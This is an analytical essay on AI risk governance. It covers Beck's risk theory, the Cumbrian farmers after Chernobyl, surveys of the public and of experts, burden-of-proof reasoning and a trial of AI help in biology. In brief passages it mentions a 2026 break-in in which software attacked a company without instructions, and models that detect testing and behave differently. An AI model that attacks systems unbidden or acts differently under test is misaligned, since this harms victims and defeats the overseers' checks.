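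The accusation of data theft has had a mixed result. In June 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

Other cases concern how people use chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, relying on his saved conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility. Musk, who signed the letter about more distant dangers in 2023, owns the social network X. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after users prompted its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children.

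### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general intelligence

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres tried to explain why harms like these rank below hypothetical ones. They examined the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual task. They call these ideas the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to transcend human limits. Longtermists give great weight to the people who might live in the far future.

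According to Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the bundle of ideologies through transhumanism back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres argue that its supporters share communities and funders, and expect AGI to bring either utopia or doom. Both expectations make it seem urgent for the right people to build AGI. A company can then present itself as protecting humanity while avoiding responsibility for workers, users and the environment. Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI do not hold these views.

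Their most useful argument, in the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An investigator could show that Impact Pro was failing because it had a stated purpose to compare with its results, which a general chatbot lacks. Commercial definitions of AGI do not help much either. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits.

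Developers could reply that they do test general models for particular dangers, such as helping someone make biological weapons. This answers part of the argument, but a model that passes those tests may still be unfit to screen job applicants or triage patients.

The argument from the history of the ideas is less persuasive. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered correlation and regression, and researchers who expose discrimination use both. A claim's bad origin, like the self-interest of the person making it, is a reason to check the claim but does not refute it. The bundle also groups many effective altruists, who want to slow AI down, with effective accelerationists, who want to speed it up. That difference matters a great deal to a legislator, yet DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that the two groups' visions are "more or less identical". Geoffrey Hinton,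 who came to his fears about AI from outside these communities, is also hard to fit into an account of shared ideology.

### Existing law and harms without precedent

A more practical objection is that the law already covers many of these harms. New York's regulators could act on the health algorithm because state law prohibited insurers from using discriminatory algorithms, as Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reported. Authors recovered money from Anthropic under ordinary copyright law. On this view, governments should enforce the rules they have and save new definitions of risk for dangers that courts cannot address.

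Ethics researchers can answer that the ban did not help the patients whom the software had already passed over, because nobody outside the company had shown that it was biased. Murder and cyberattacks were also illegal before California passed SB 53, and legislators still wanted developers to look for those dangers in advance. If existing law is no reason to ignore catastrophic risks, it seems to be no reason to ignore discrimination either. The objection does succeed against anyone who wants a new statute for every listed harm, because access to records and a duty to test would often be enough.

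Researchers on catastrophic risk have a stronger objection, that a method based on documented harm only looks backwards and so cannot deal with extinction. Less extreme harms may also be irreversible by the time an audit is complete.

Researchers collect records of past harms partly to anticipate new ones. Shelby and colleagues meant their taxonomy for people designing systems. In a press report held by the AI Incident Database, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani argued that developers should routinely run tests like Obermeyer's before deploying an algorithm. The tests need not be large. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, used Obermeyer's cost example to test a method for choosing a less biased target for an algorithm to predict, and needed data on only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available.

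Starting from documented harms works when the next harm resembles an earlier one. An auditor who knows about the cost example will look for similar errors in lending or hiring. The approach helps much less with a kind of event that has no precedent, where the ethics researchers' evidence cannot replace capability tests.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has blurred the division between ethics researchers and researchers on catastrophic risk. It meets ethics researchers' standard of evidence, because there are logs, a victim and identifiable companies, but it involved the kind of system that researchers on catastrophic risk had warned about. Software that attacks a company without instructions doesn't obviously fit under any of Shelby and colleagues' five headings, though it is easily covered by DAIR's rule that builders must answer for what their products do.

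## The case for giving the public and those affected a say

In their reply to the open letter of 2023, DAIR's researchers wanted migrants, content moderators and artists to have a say in how companies build AI. Beck had wanted much the same for technological risks in general. In his Seoul lecture he only asks how far the people worst affected should help to write the rules, but in his 2009 article he goes further. He raises the prospect of "a democratization of the relations of definitional power" and argues that people who live with the side effects of other people's decisions should have a legal right to a say in them, even across borders. He admits that this would require radically reconstructing national and international law, but he names no body that would hear such a claim or decide who may bring one.

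Three arguments support giving the public and those affected a say, and Beck tends not to separate them. The argument from consent, which is closest to his own words, is that people who may be hurt by a risk someone else takes have a claim to agree or refuse, even if they understand the hazard less well than experts do. The argument from local knowledge is that people who live or work with a hazard know things about it that specialists do not. The last argument is that specialists have employers, funders and reputations to protect, and outsiders can ask questions that specialists would rather avoid.

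These arguments support different arrangements. Getting consent requires giving everyone exposed a voice and some power to refuse. Using local knowledge requires a few experienced people, brought in early enough to change a test or a plan. Correcting for the experts' interests does not require affected people, since jurors with no stake in the outcome, or rival experts, might do it better.

### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

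The best-known evidence for lay knowledge comes from north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto British uplands. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, saying the ban would last three weeks.

Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Officials had found about 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. A lamb loses half its caesium roughly every 12 days. At that rate, a lamb starting at 1,500 would drop below the limit in a week and reach about 450 in three weeks, provided it ate no more caesium.

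Scientists expected the soil to lock up the caesium, because their research had shown that lowland clay does. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so plant roots took it up and the sheep kept eating it. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with the farmers. Officials advised them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. The farmers knew that valley grass was so scarce that the extra sheep would strip it within days and put the next year's lambs at risk. One official expected contamination levels to fall once the sheep were eating bought-in feed such as straw, but a farmer said no sheep would eat straw.

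Scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading different amounts on fenced plots and comparing the sheep on each. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

Farmers also saw how officials produced the numbers. One described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test. The man with the counter tested them again and got the number down to three. Public statements left out this uncertainty, which reduced the farmers' trust.

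The dispute over the source of the caesium is less clear. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same hills and the authorities had kept much of the story secret. Scientists replied that the mix of caesium isotopes matched Chernobyl's. Fresh fallout contained about two parts of caesium-137 to one of the shorter-lived caesium-134, while the ratio in older Sellafield material was about ten to one. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. When farmers asked for pre-1986 measurements from the hilltops, the ministry first sent a document with only later data, and then figures for the coast.

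So the farmers had good reason to doubt the official account, but those who blamed Sellafield for nearly everything claimed more than the evidence supported. The farmers' knowledge of sheep could not have corrected the original prediction, which was wrong about soil chemistry. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known better and had warned the government. The case supports the claim that farmers should have helped design the remedies, and the separate claim that officials should have listened to more than one kind of scientist.

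Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of later research modelled on Wynne's, objects that local people had great trouble understanding the science and seldom knew where to find reliable information. That is probably true of most people near most hazards. Wynne's farmers were a narrower group than "the public", because they were specialists in a trade that the official measures disrupted.

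The restrictions lasted 26 years. According to Nisbet, farmers helped the monitoring teams during that time and discussed the readings with them. In 1997 farmers and other interested groups considered alternatives, such as improving the upland pasture or giving sheep a compound that reduces their uptake of caesium, and rejected many of them. The restrictions ended after the Food Standards Agency began assessing how much radiation a person would get from eating the meat, rather than how much caesium it contained. Under the new measure, a lamb above the old limit could be safe. The highest estimated dose was 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the level that radiation authorities typically use as a reference.

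The agency discussed these findings with farmers at a workshop in August 2010, held a public consultation that drew 15 responses, and lifted the restrictions on 1 June 2012. Nisbet presents this as a success for shared expertise, but she helped run the 1997 talks and works for the international commission whose guidance prompted the new measure. Relations with local officials and scientists clearly improved, though by her own account radiation specialists changed the definition and farmers commented on it.

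### What publics and experts worry about

Opinion surveys give people much less of a say, but they cover far more people. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published one of the most useful comparisons of public and expert opinion. It had surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, choosing the experts from people who wrote for or spoke at AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

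| | American adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

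The public and experts agree about misinformation and bias. Of the particular harms, they differ most on jobs. Experts may know more about the technology, but they may also have less reason to fear for their own work, and a survey cannot separate these explanations. When the public disagrees with experts, the cause could be ignorance or greater exposure to the harm.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British respondents in late 2024. 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

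Pollsters influence these results by choosing the questions. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a limit of that kind, and few people would say they support building something that has not been proven safe. Academic surveys can also skew results, though less obviously. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that much of this research asks about effects on society, such as bias, and so presumes that the tools work. Someone whose main complaint is that a chatbot keeps failing at its job may have no way to report that. The paper also describes an earlier study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. The finding about knowledge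 casts doubt on the idea that better information would calm the public.

The most detailed recent ranking of AI risks comes from experts alone. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries from universities, industry, government and civil society. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 risks, which an earlier project had condensed from 74 existing lists.

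For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five highest averages if governments and companies did nothing new:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
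| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the top risk from the fifth, so the order means little. But the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and put none below 5% even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. Environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10% with those precautions, as did weapons and dangerous capabilities.

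There are good reasons to distrust these percentages. The panellists were risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and they rated only subjects they worked on. Saeri and colleagues point out that such people may be more worried than other experts and that they have no record of accurate forecasting. The probabilities also depend on the financial threshold for a catastrophe, which the researchers raised from $10 billion to $100 billion during a pilot because some risks already cost more than the lower figure each year. The panel was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America.

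The choice of experts also matters. Pew's conference speakers were mostly calm about jobs, while this panel thought inequality and unemployment could be catastrophic. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a government could find a respectable panel to support either reassurance or alarm.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts but not the public. The experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, typically scoring them 4 or 5 out of 5, but gave them only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers and public authorities scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. These ratings resemble Beck's division between those who take risks and those who receive them, though most of the experts belonged to neither group. One panellist argued that affected people lack the leverage to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace accountability. That is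 sensible, but people with no duty to fix a danger may still have a right to help define it. The study combined duty, ability and causal influence in a single score, so its results cannot show whether the experts would agree.

### What participation has changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. Researchers trained one model on each list and found that the model with the public's rules was about as capable as the other and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. The experiment's lasting effect was small. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise,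 on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge possible answers to contentious questions, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others, including one to allow political content tailored to particular groups. It may have been right to reject that change, but the company chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. In both exercises the public advised on how a chatbot should behave, and neither company asked how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it should stop.

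Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and gave ministers their recommendations. European negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence later policy but not the law's definitions of risk.

The European Code of Practice involved participants at a better stage, as nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals could comment on successive drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers need only consider. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the process that month because it thought the text did too little to protect access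 to reliable information.

Legislative hearings have had the clearest effect, though on a narrower subject. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She sued the company and testified for a California bill on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support near the end because they thought amendments had weakened the bill. Even so, Garcia helped get the law to recognize a harm that no frontier developer's risk threshold covered.

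Garcia knew what had happened because she could read the messages. People rejected by a biased hiring tool would have no such evidence to bring to a hearing until somebody with access to the records identified them.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that public opinion changes too easily to guide rules that must last for years. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Some researchers have tested whether headlines about extinction can cause such shifts.

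General attitudes have been steadier. Pew found that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Wynne's work in Cumbria also shows how a small shift in the balance of people's loyalties can look like fickleness. The farmers seemed to turn suddenly from accepting the nuclear industry to suspecting it, but they had held private doubts for years and kept quiet partly because relatives and neighbours worked at Sellafield. A survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

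Experts' rankings can also depend on the question they are asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone on their panel to pick three top concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came twentieth when specialists scored its severity.

A more troubling objection is that inviting people to take part can make a decision look legitimate when others have already settled it. The Belgian panel is open to that criticism, and so are company exercises in which the host can discard whatever it dislikes. Participants can test the terms of an exercise by asking whether the decision is still open, who wrote the questions, and whether the organiser must explain in public why it rejected their advice. This is a better reply than the usual one, that exclusion is worse, which is true but sets a low standard. The European drafting process partly meets these tests. Its published drafts let anyone see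 discrimination move down the list, and a campaign group could embarrass the organisers by leaving.

Citizens can take part in making real decisions. In the Swiss canton of Aargau in the 1990s, randomly selected citizens, with help from scientists, agreed on where to put a landfill by ruling out the alternatives step by step. There were a few possible sites, and everyone knew which communities might get the landfill. The citizens' agreement could not guarantee that the site would still be safe twenty years later, which remained a question for engineers.

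AI has no such boundary, and this is the hardest objection to relying on consent. A model trained in California may reject a job applicant in Spain or help someone attack a hospital in Brazil, and if a model could cause human extinction, everyone alive would be entitled to refuse. Beck accepts this, and his minimum standard is that a society taking a major risk should give outsiders the same moral and legal standing as its own members, and should even put the interests of vulnerable foreigners above those of its citizens. A legislature that answers only to its own voters seems unlikely to adopt that rule.

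The demand for local knowledge is easier to meet across borders, because it requires hearing from particular people rather than whole populations. In May 2023, more than 150 workers in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for companies including Meta and OpenAI voted to form a union. They know what that work does to people, and a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento could hear their evidence without a world parliament. Most other people abroad will realistically either have no voice or have someone speak for them without their permission, as the campaigners in Westphalia did when they opposed a reactor in Bulgaria.

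## Who must prove what, and how strongly

A regulator in Brussels could hear evidence from content moderators in Nairobi and still not know what to do, because testimony can suggest a harm without establishing it. The decision then depends on two rules, the burden of proof and the standard of proof. The burden determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses when there is too little of it. The standard determines how strong the evidence must be. British ministers placed the burden on the people who suspected that beef was unsafe, so for years uncertainty counted as safety. In the dispute over AI, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about both rules.

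### False alarms and missed harms

People deciding whether to act against a possible danger can make two kinds of error. They can raise a false alarm by taking precautions against a danger that doesn't exist, for instance by withdrawing a harmless drug, or miss a harm by doing nothing about a real danger. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a missed harm, and p the probability that the danger is real.

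Precaution turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Precaution is therefore cheaper whenever p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F. Solving for p gives the probability above which precaution pays:

p* = F / (F + M)

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

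Suppose a health ministry and a manufacturer review the same studies of a food additive and agree that there is a 5% chance that it makes people ill. The ministry thinks leaving a harmful additive on sale would do 99 times as much harm as banning a safe one, so its threshold for a ban is 1% and it wants the additive off the shelves. The manufacturer thinks it would do only four times as much harm, so its threshold is 20% and it wants to keep selling. New studies will bring them to the same verdict only if they push the probability below 1% or above 20%.

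The formula simplifies real decisions. M has to mean the harm that a precaution would prevent, minus what the precaution costs. If a ban would prevent only half the expected harm, M falls from 99F to 49.5F and the threshold roughly doubles, to 2%. People also disagree about whose losses to count. Still, the formula helps to show what a dispute is about. Price's rule about catastrophes follows from it because the threshold falls as M grows, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to drastic measures against AI follows because the threshold rises with F.

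### What 300 clean tests prove

Passing every test does not show that a system is safe. If a system fails at a rate q, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − q) to the power n. A system that fails once in 100 uses would pass 300 tests about 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.049. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of tests, an approximation called the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the system could still fail in up to about 1% of uses.

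That is weak assurance for a product with many users, since a system that fails in one of every 100 conversations would fail 10,000 times in a million. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

The consequences of error also determine how much testing is enough. Someone who accepts a failure rate of up to 20% can stop after 14 clean tests, while someone who insists on less than 1% needs 299. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the number of tests matters much less.

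### Rudner and Heather Douglas on inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner drew a general conclusion about science from such cases. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that scientists need stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

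Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. This division of labour is attractive and suits the formula, in which p comes from the scientist and F and M come from everyone else. Rudner had already answered this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that number.

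Heather Douglas developed this answer in 2000 by examining the small judgements that go into a risk estimate. (She is not the Douglas who wrote with Lacey and Howard about domination.) Her main example is a 1978 study of rats fed dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times over twelve years and disagreed about how many of the growths were cancers. The panel that read them for the paper industry in 1990 found the fewest cancers. A pathologist judging a borderline slide must risk either a false alarm or a missed harm, before anyone calculates a probability.

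In her later work, Douglas thinks values unavoidably help decide how much evidence is enough, but she rules out using them in place of evidence. A company scientist may, if open about the reason, demand more evidence of danger because a recall would be costly, but may not deny the danger for that reason. The distinction is clear in principle, though an outsider who sees only the final report often cannot tell which the scientist has done.

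### Beck on acceptable levels

Beck was angrier about this than the philosophers. In the English edition of *Risk Society* (1992), he argues that scientists who raise the standard of proof shrink "the circle of recognized risks" and so permit the risks left outside it. Scientists who make a mistake risk damage to their reputation, while the people exposed risk liver damage or cancer. When many firms pollute, strict proof against any one of them is impossible, so Japanese judges accepted a statistical correlation between pollution levels and disease, and several firms had to pay large damages. That standard must also make some firms pay for illnesses they did not cause, a problem Beck doesn't consider.

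Beck is most scornful of acceptable levels, the legal limits on how much of a toxic substance may be present in food, air or water. They permit some poisoning, he writes, and then define it as harmless. Substances without a limit may circulate freely, and officials needed three or four years to assess a new compound while people went on using it. The limits also apply to one substance at a time, although people absorb many at once. Beck compares this to a gang of poisoners who ask the judge to acquit them because each gave the victim less than the limit.

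He also doubts that anyone knows where the limit should be. One form of dioxin is 10 to 20 times as toxic to guinea pigs as to mice, and 3,000 to 5,000 times as toxic to guinea pigs as to hamsters, so it is hard to infer from animal tests what dose a person can tolerate. The only reliable experiment is to release the substance, and nobody records the results. Those who fall ill have to collect the evidence themselves, which Beck calls an "inverted burden of proof".

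His argument about lists and sums is still strong, but his alternative, a rule against poisoning anyone at all, is not. Modern instruments can detect traces of almost everything, so a limit of zero would ban most food. Toxicologists also allow for what they don't know by dividing the highest dose that does not harm animals, commonly by 100, to set the limit for people. That factor is a convention, but it errs toward protecting the people exposed.

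AI policy now uses the same vocabulary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the companies' frameworks as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level". Beck's objections apply fairly well here too. The frameworks require no test for harms that lack a threshold, such as discrimination, and each company mostly assesses its own models, though the public is exposed to all of them together.

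European officials once tried to regulate risk without weighing it against cost. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) traced a phrase in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, which told developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from the law on medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers ignore economic considerations. In the formula, that makes F zero, which lowers the threshold to zero, so any conceivable risk requires more work. Certifiers reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so costs still affected decisions but inspectors could not see how. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, with guidance from regulators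 and a say for the people affected. The final AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and, in practice, leaves them to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Proof before sale and proof after harm

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture. In response, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries, it required them to show that the drugs worked as well. The European Union later made a similar change for chemicals. About 100,000 substances already on sale in 1981 could stay on the market without new tests unless the authorities found a problem. Since 2007, the REACH regulation has required companies to register substances with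 safety data, under a rule called "no data, no market".

Liability law leaves the seller free to begin and requires the injured person to prove the case afterwards.

| | Medicines | Chemicals under REACH | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence | Manufacturer | Manufacturer or importer | Injured person |
| When | Before sale | Before sale, from one tonne a year | After the injury |
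| What they must show | Safety and effectiveness | Hazards and how to use the substance safely | A fault or defect, an injury and a causal link, usually as more likely than not |
| If the evidence is insufficient | No sale | No sale | No compensation |

Requiring proof before sale prevents more harm, but it delays useful products, and patients who die while waiting for a drug rarely know that a rule delayed it. The company also produces most of the evidence about its own product. REACH returns part of the burden to authorities, who usually have to make the case for restricting a registered substance. Liability is cheaper than proof before sale and does not require anyone to predict the harm. But it works badly for people who cannot trace an injury to its source, like the rejected job applicants in the earlier example, and it cannot work at all after human extinction.

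California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require developers to obtain approval before releasing a frontier model. Developers must publish or submit their own assessments, which is less than medicines law requires but more than liability law does. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. They allow a court to presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

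### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution often argue that it produces many false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They collected and examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and concluded that only four were cases of mistaken regulation. In the others, the danger was real or still in dispute, the authorities had never regulated it, or the critics had misdescribed what was at stake.

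One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Another was saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that later research found irrelevant to people. The others were food irradiation and a disease of maize.

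The review is good evidence that critics compiled their lists carelessly. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken in general, because its cases came from those lists and not from a sample of all regulations. The reviewers did not count a case as a false alarm if scientists were still arguing about it, although some of those cases may yet prove to be false alarms. False alarms are also harder to discover than missed harms, because missed harms produce patients, whereas researchers often stop studying a substance once it is banned. The agency had been recommending more precaution since 2001, so it was not a neutral host for the review.

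AI has had at least one possible false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If the alarm was false, F was small, because researchers lost nine months' access to one model.

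### The biology trial

The best public experiment on AI and biological risk produced evidence that opposing sides can use. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

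The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance. People with AI did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further through 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models often gave wrong answers on the genetic engineering task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

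So few people finished that the researchers could learn little from the main comparison. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the results were in. They estimated that, for a typical task, access to AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. If 100 people in 1,000 would succeed without AI, the best estimate with AI is 142, with a plausible range of 74 to 262.

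A developer who thinks critics must prove danger can point out that the registered test found no significant effect, and that AI might have made novices slightly worse. A biosecurity official who thinks developers must prove safety can point to the upper end of the estimated range, where AI more than doubles success, and to the statistical model's 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. Both describe the trial correctly. A court hearing a claim after an attack might reach a third verdict. Of 142 successes, AI would account for only 42, or 30%, so a victim could not show that a particular attacker would probably have failed without AI. If AI multiplied successes by 2.62, the share would be 62%, and the victim might win.

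Both sides can also overstate their case. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so "no significant difference" was the likely result even if AI had doubled them. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance would have required about 430 people in each group. The 85.5% figure is the probability that AI gave some help with a typical task, and it is weak evidence of how likely someone is to build a weapon. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial is also fairly strong evidence against claims that the models of mid-2025 made novices five or ten times as successful.

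Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and users have both improved. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication, though the funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial.

### "Cannot rule out"

Participants used several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without the software that normally screens dangerous questions. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established this. Such a finding reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer treats the model as dangerous until someone shows that it is not.

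OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level of risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). On 7 August 2026 it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached "Critical", the level above, and applied its strictest security rules before settling the question. It confirmed the designation on 1 September.

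Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a smaller version of the rule. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. A low threshold for pausing makes sense because a pause of a few hours does less harm than another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

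These designations deserve credit, because the companies accepted costs without proof of danger. But models are passing the tests more easily, and if a company can no longer rule out danger for any new model, every new model will get the same designation. The question is then whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company has taken on the burden of proof, but its own leaders decide whether it has met that burden.

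### Marginal risk

Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had the internet to test marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. OpenAI uses a similar idea when it decides which dangers to track. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must be "net new", among other things. The test is sensible up to a point, because withholding a chatbot's answer about a poison protects nobody if a library book explains it just as well.

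The result depends on the comparison, however. Suppose ten successive models each make an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each adds little compared with its predecessor, but an attacker using the tenth is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as one who had only the internet before the first model. A company that compares its new model with rivals' existing ones can truthfully report a small marginal risk every time, just as each of Beck's poisoners could truthfully report a small dose.

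Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models, would show the total increase. But it would also attribute the effects of nine earlier releases to the tenth company, which could not undo them by withholding its own model. A moving baseline that includes earlier releases is therefore the right one for deciding whether to release a particular model. The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether the industry as a whole needs a stricter rule, but no single company has much reason to make that comparison.

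### Safety cases

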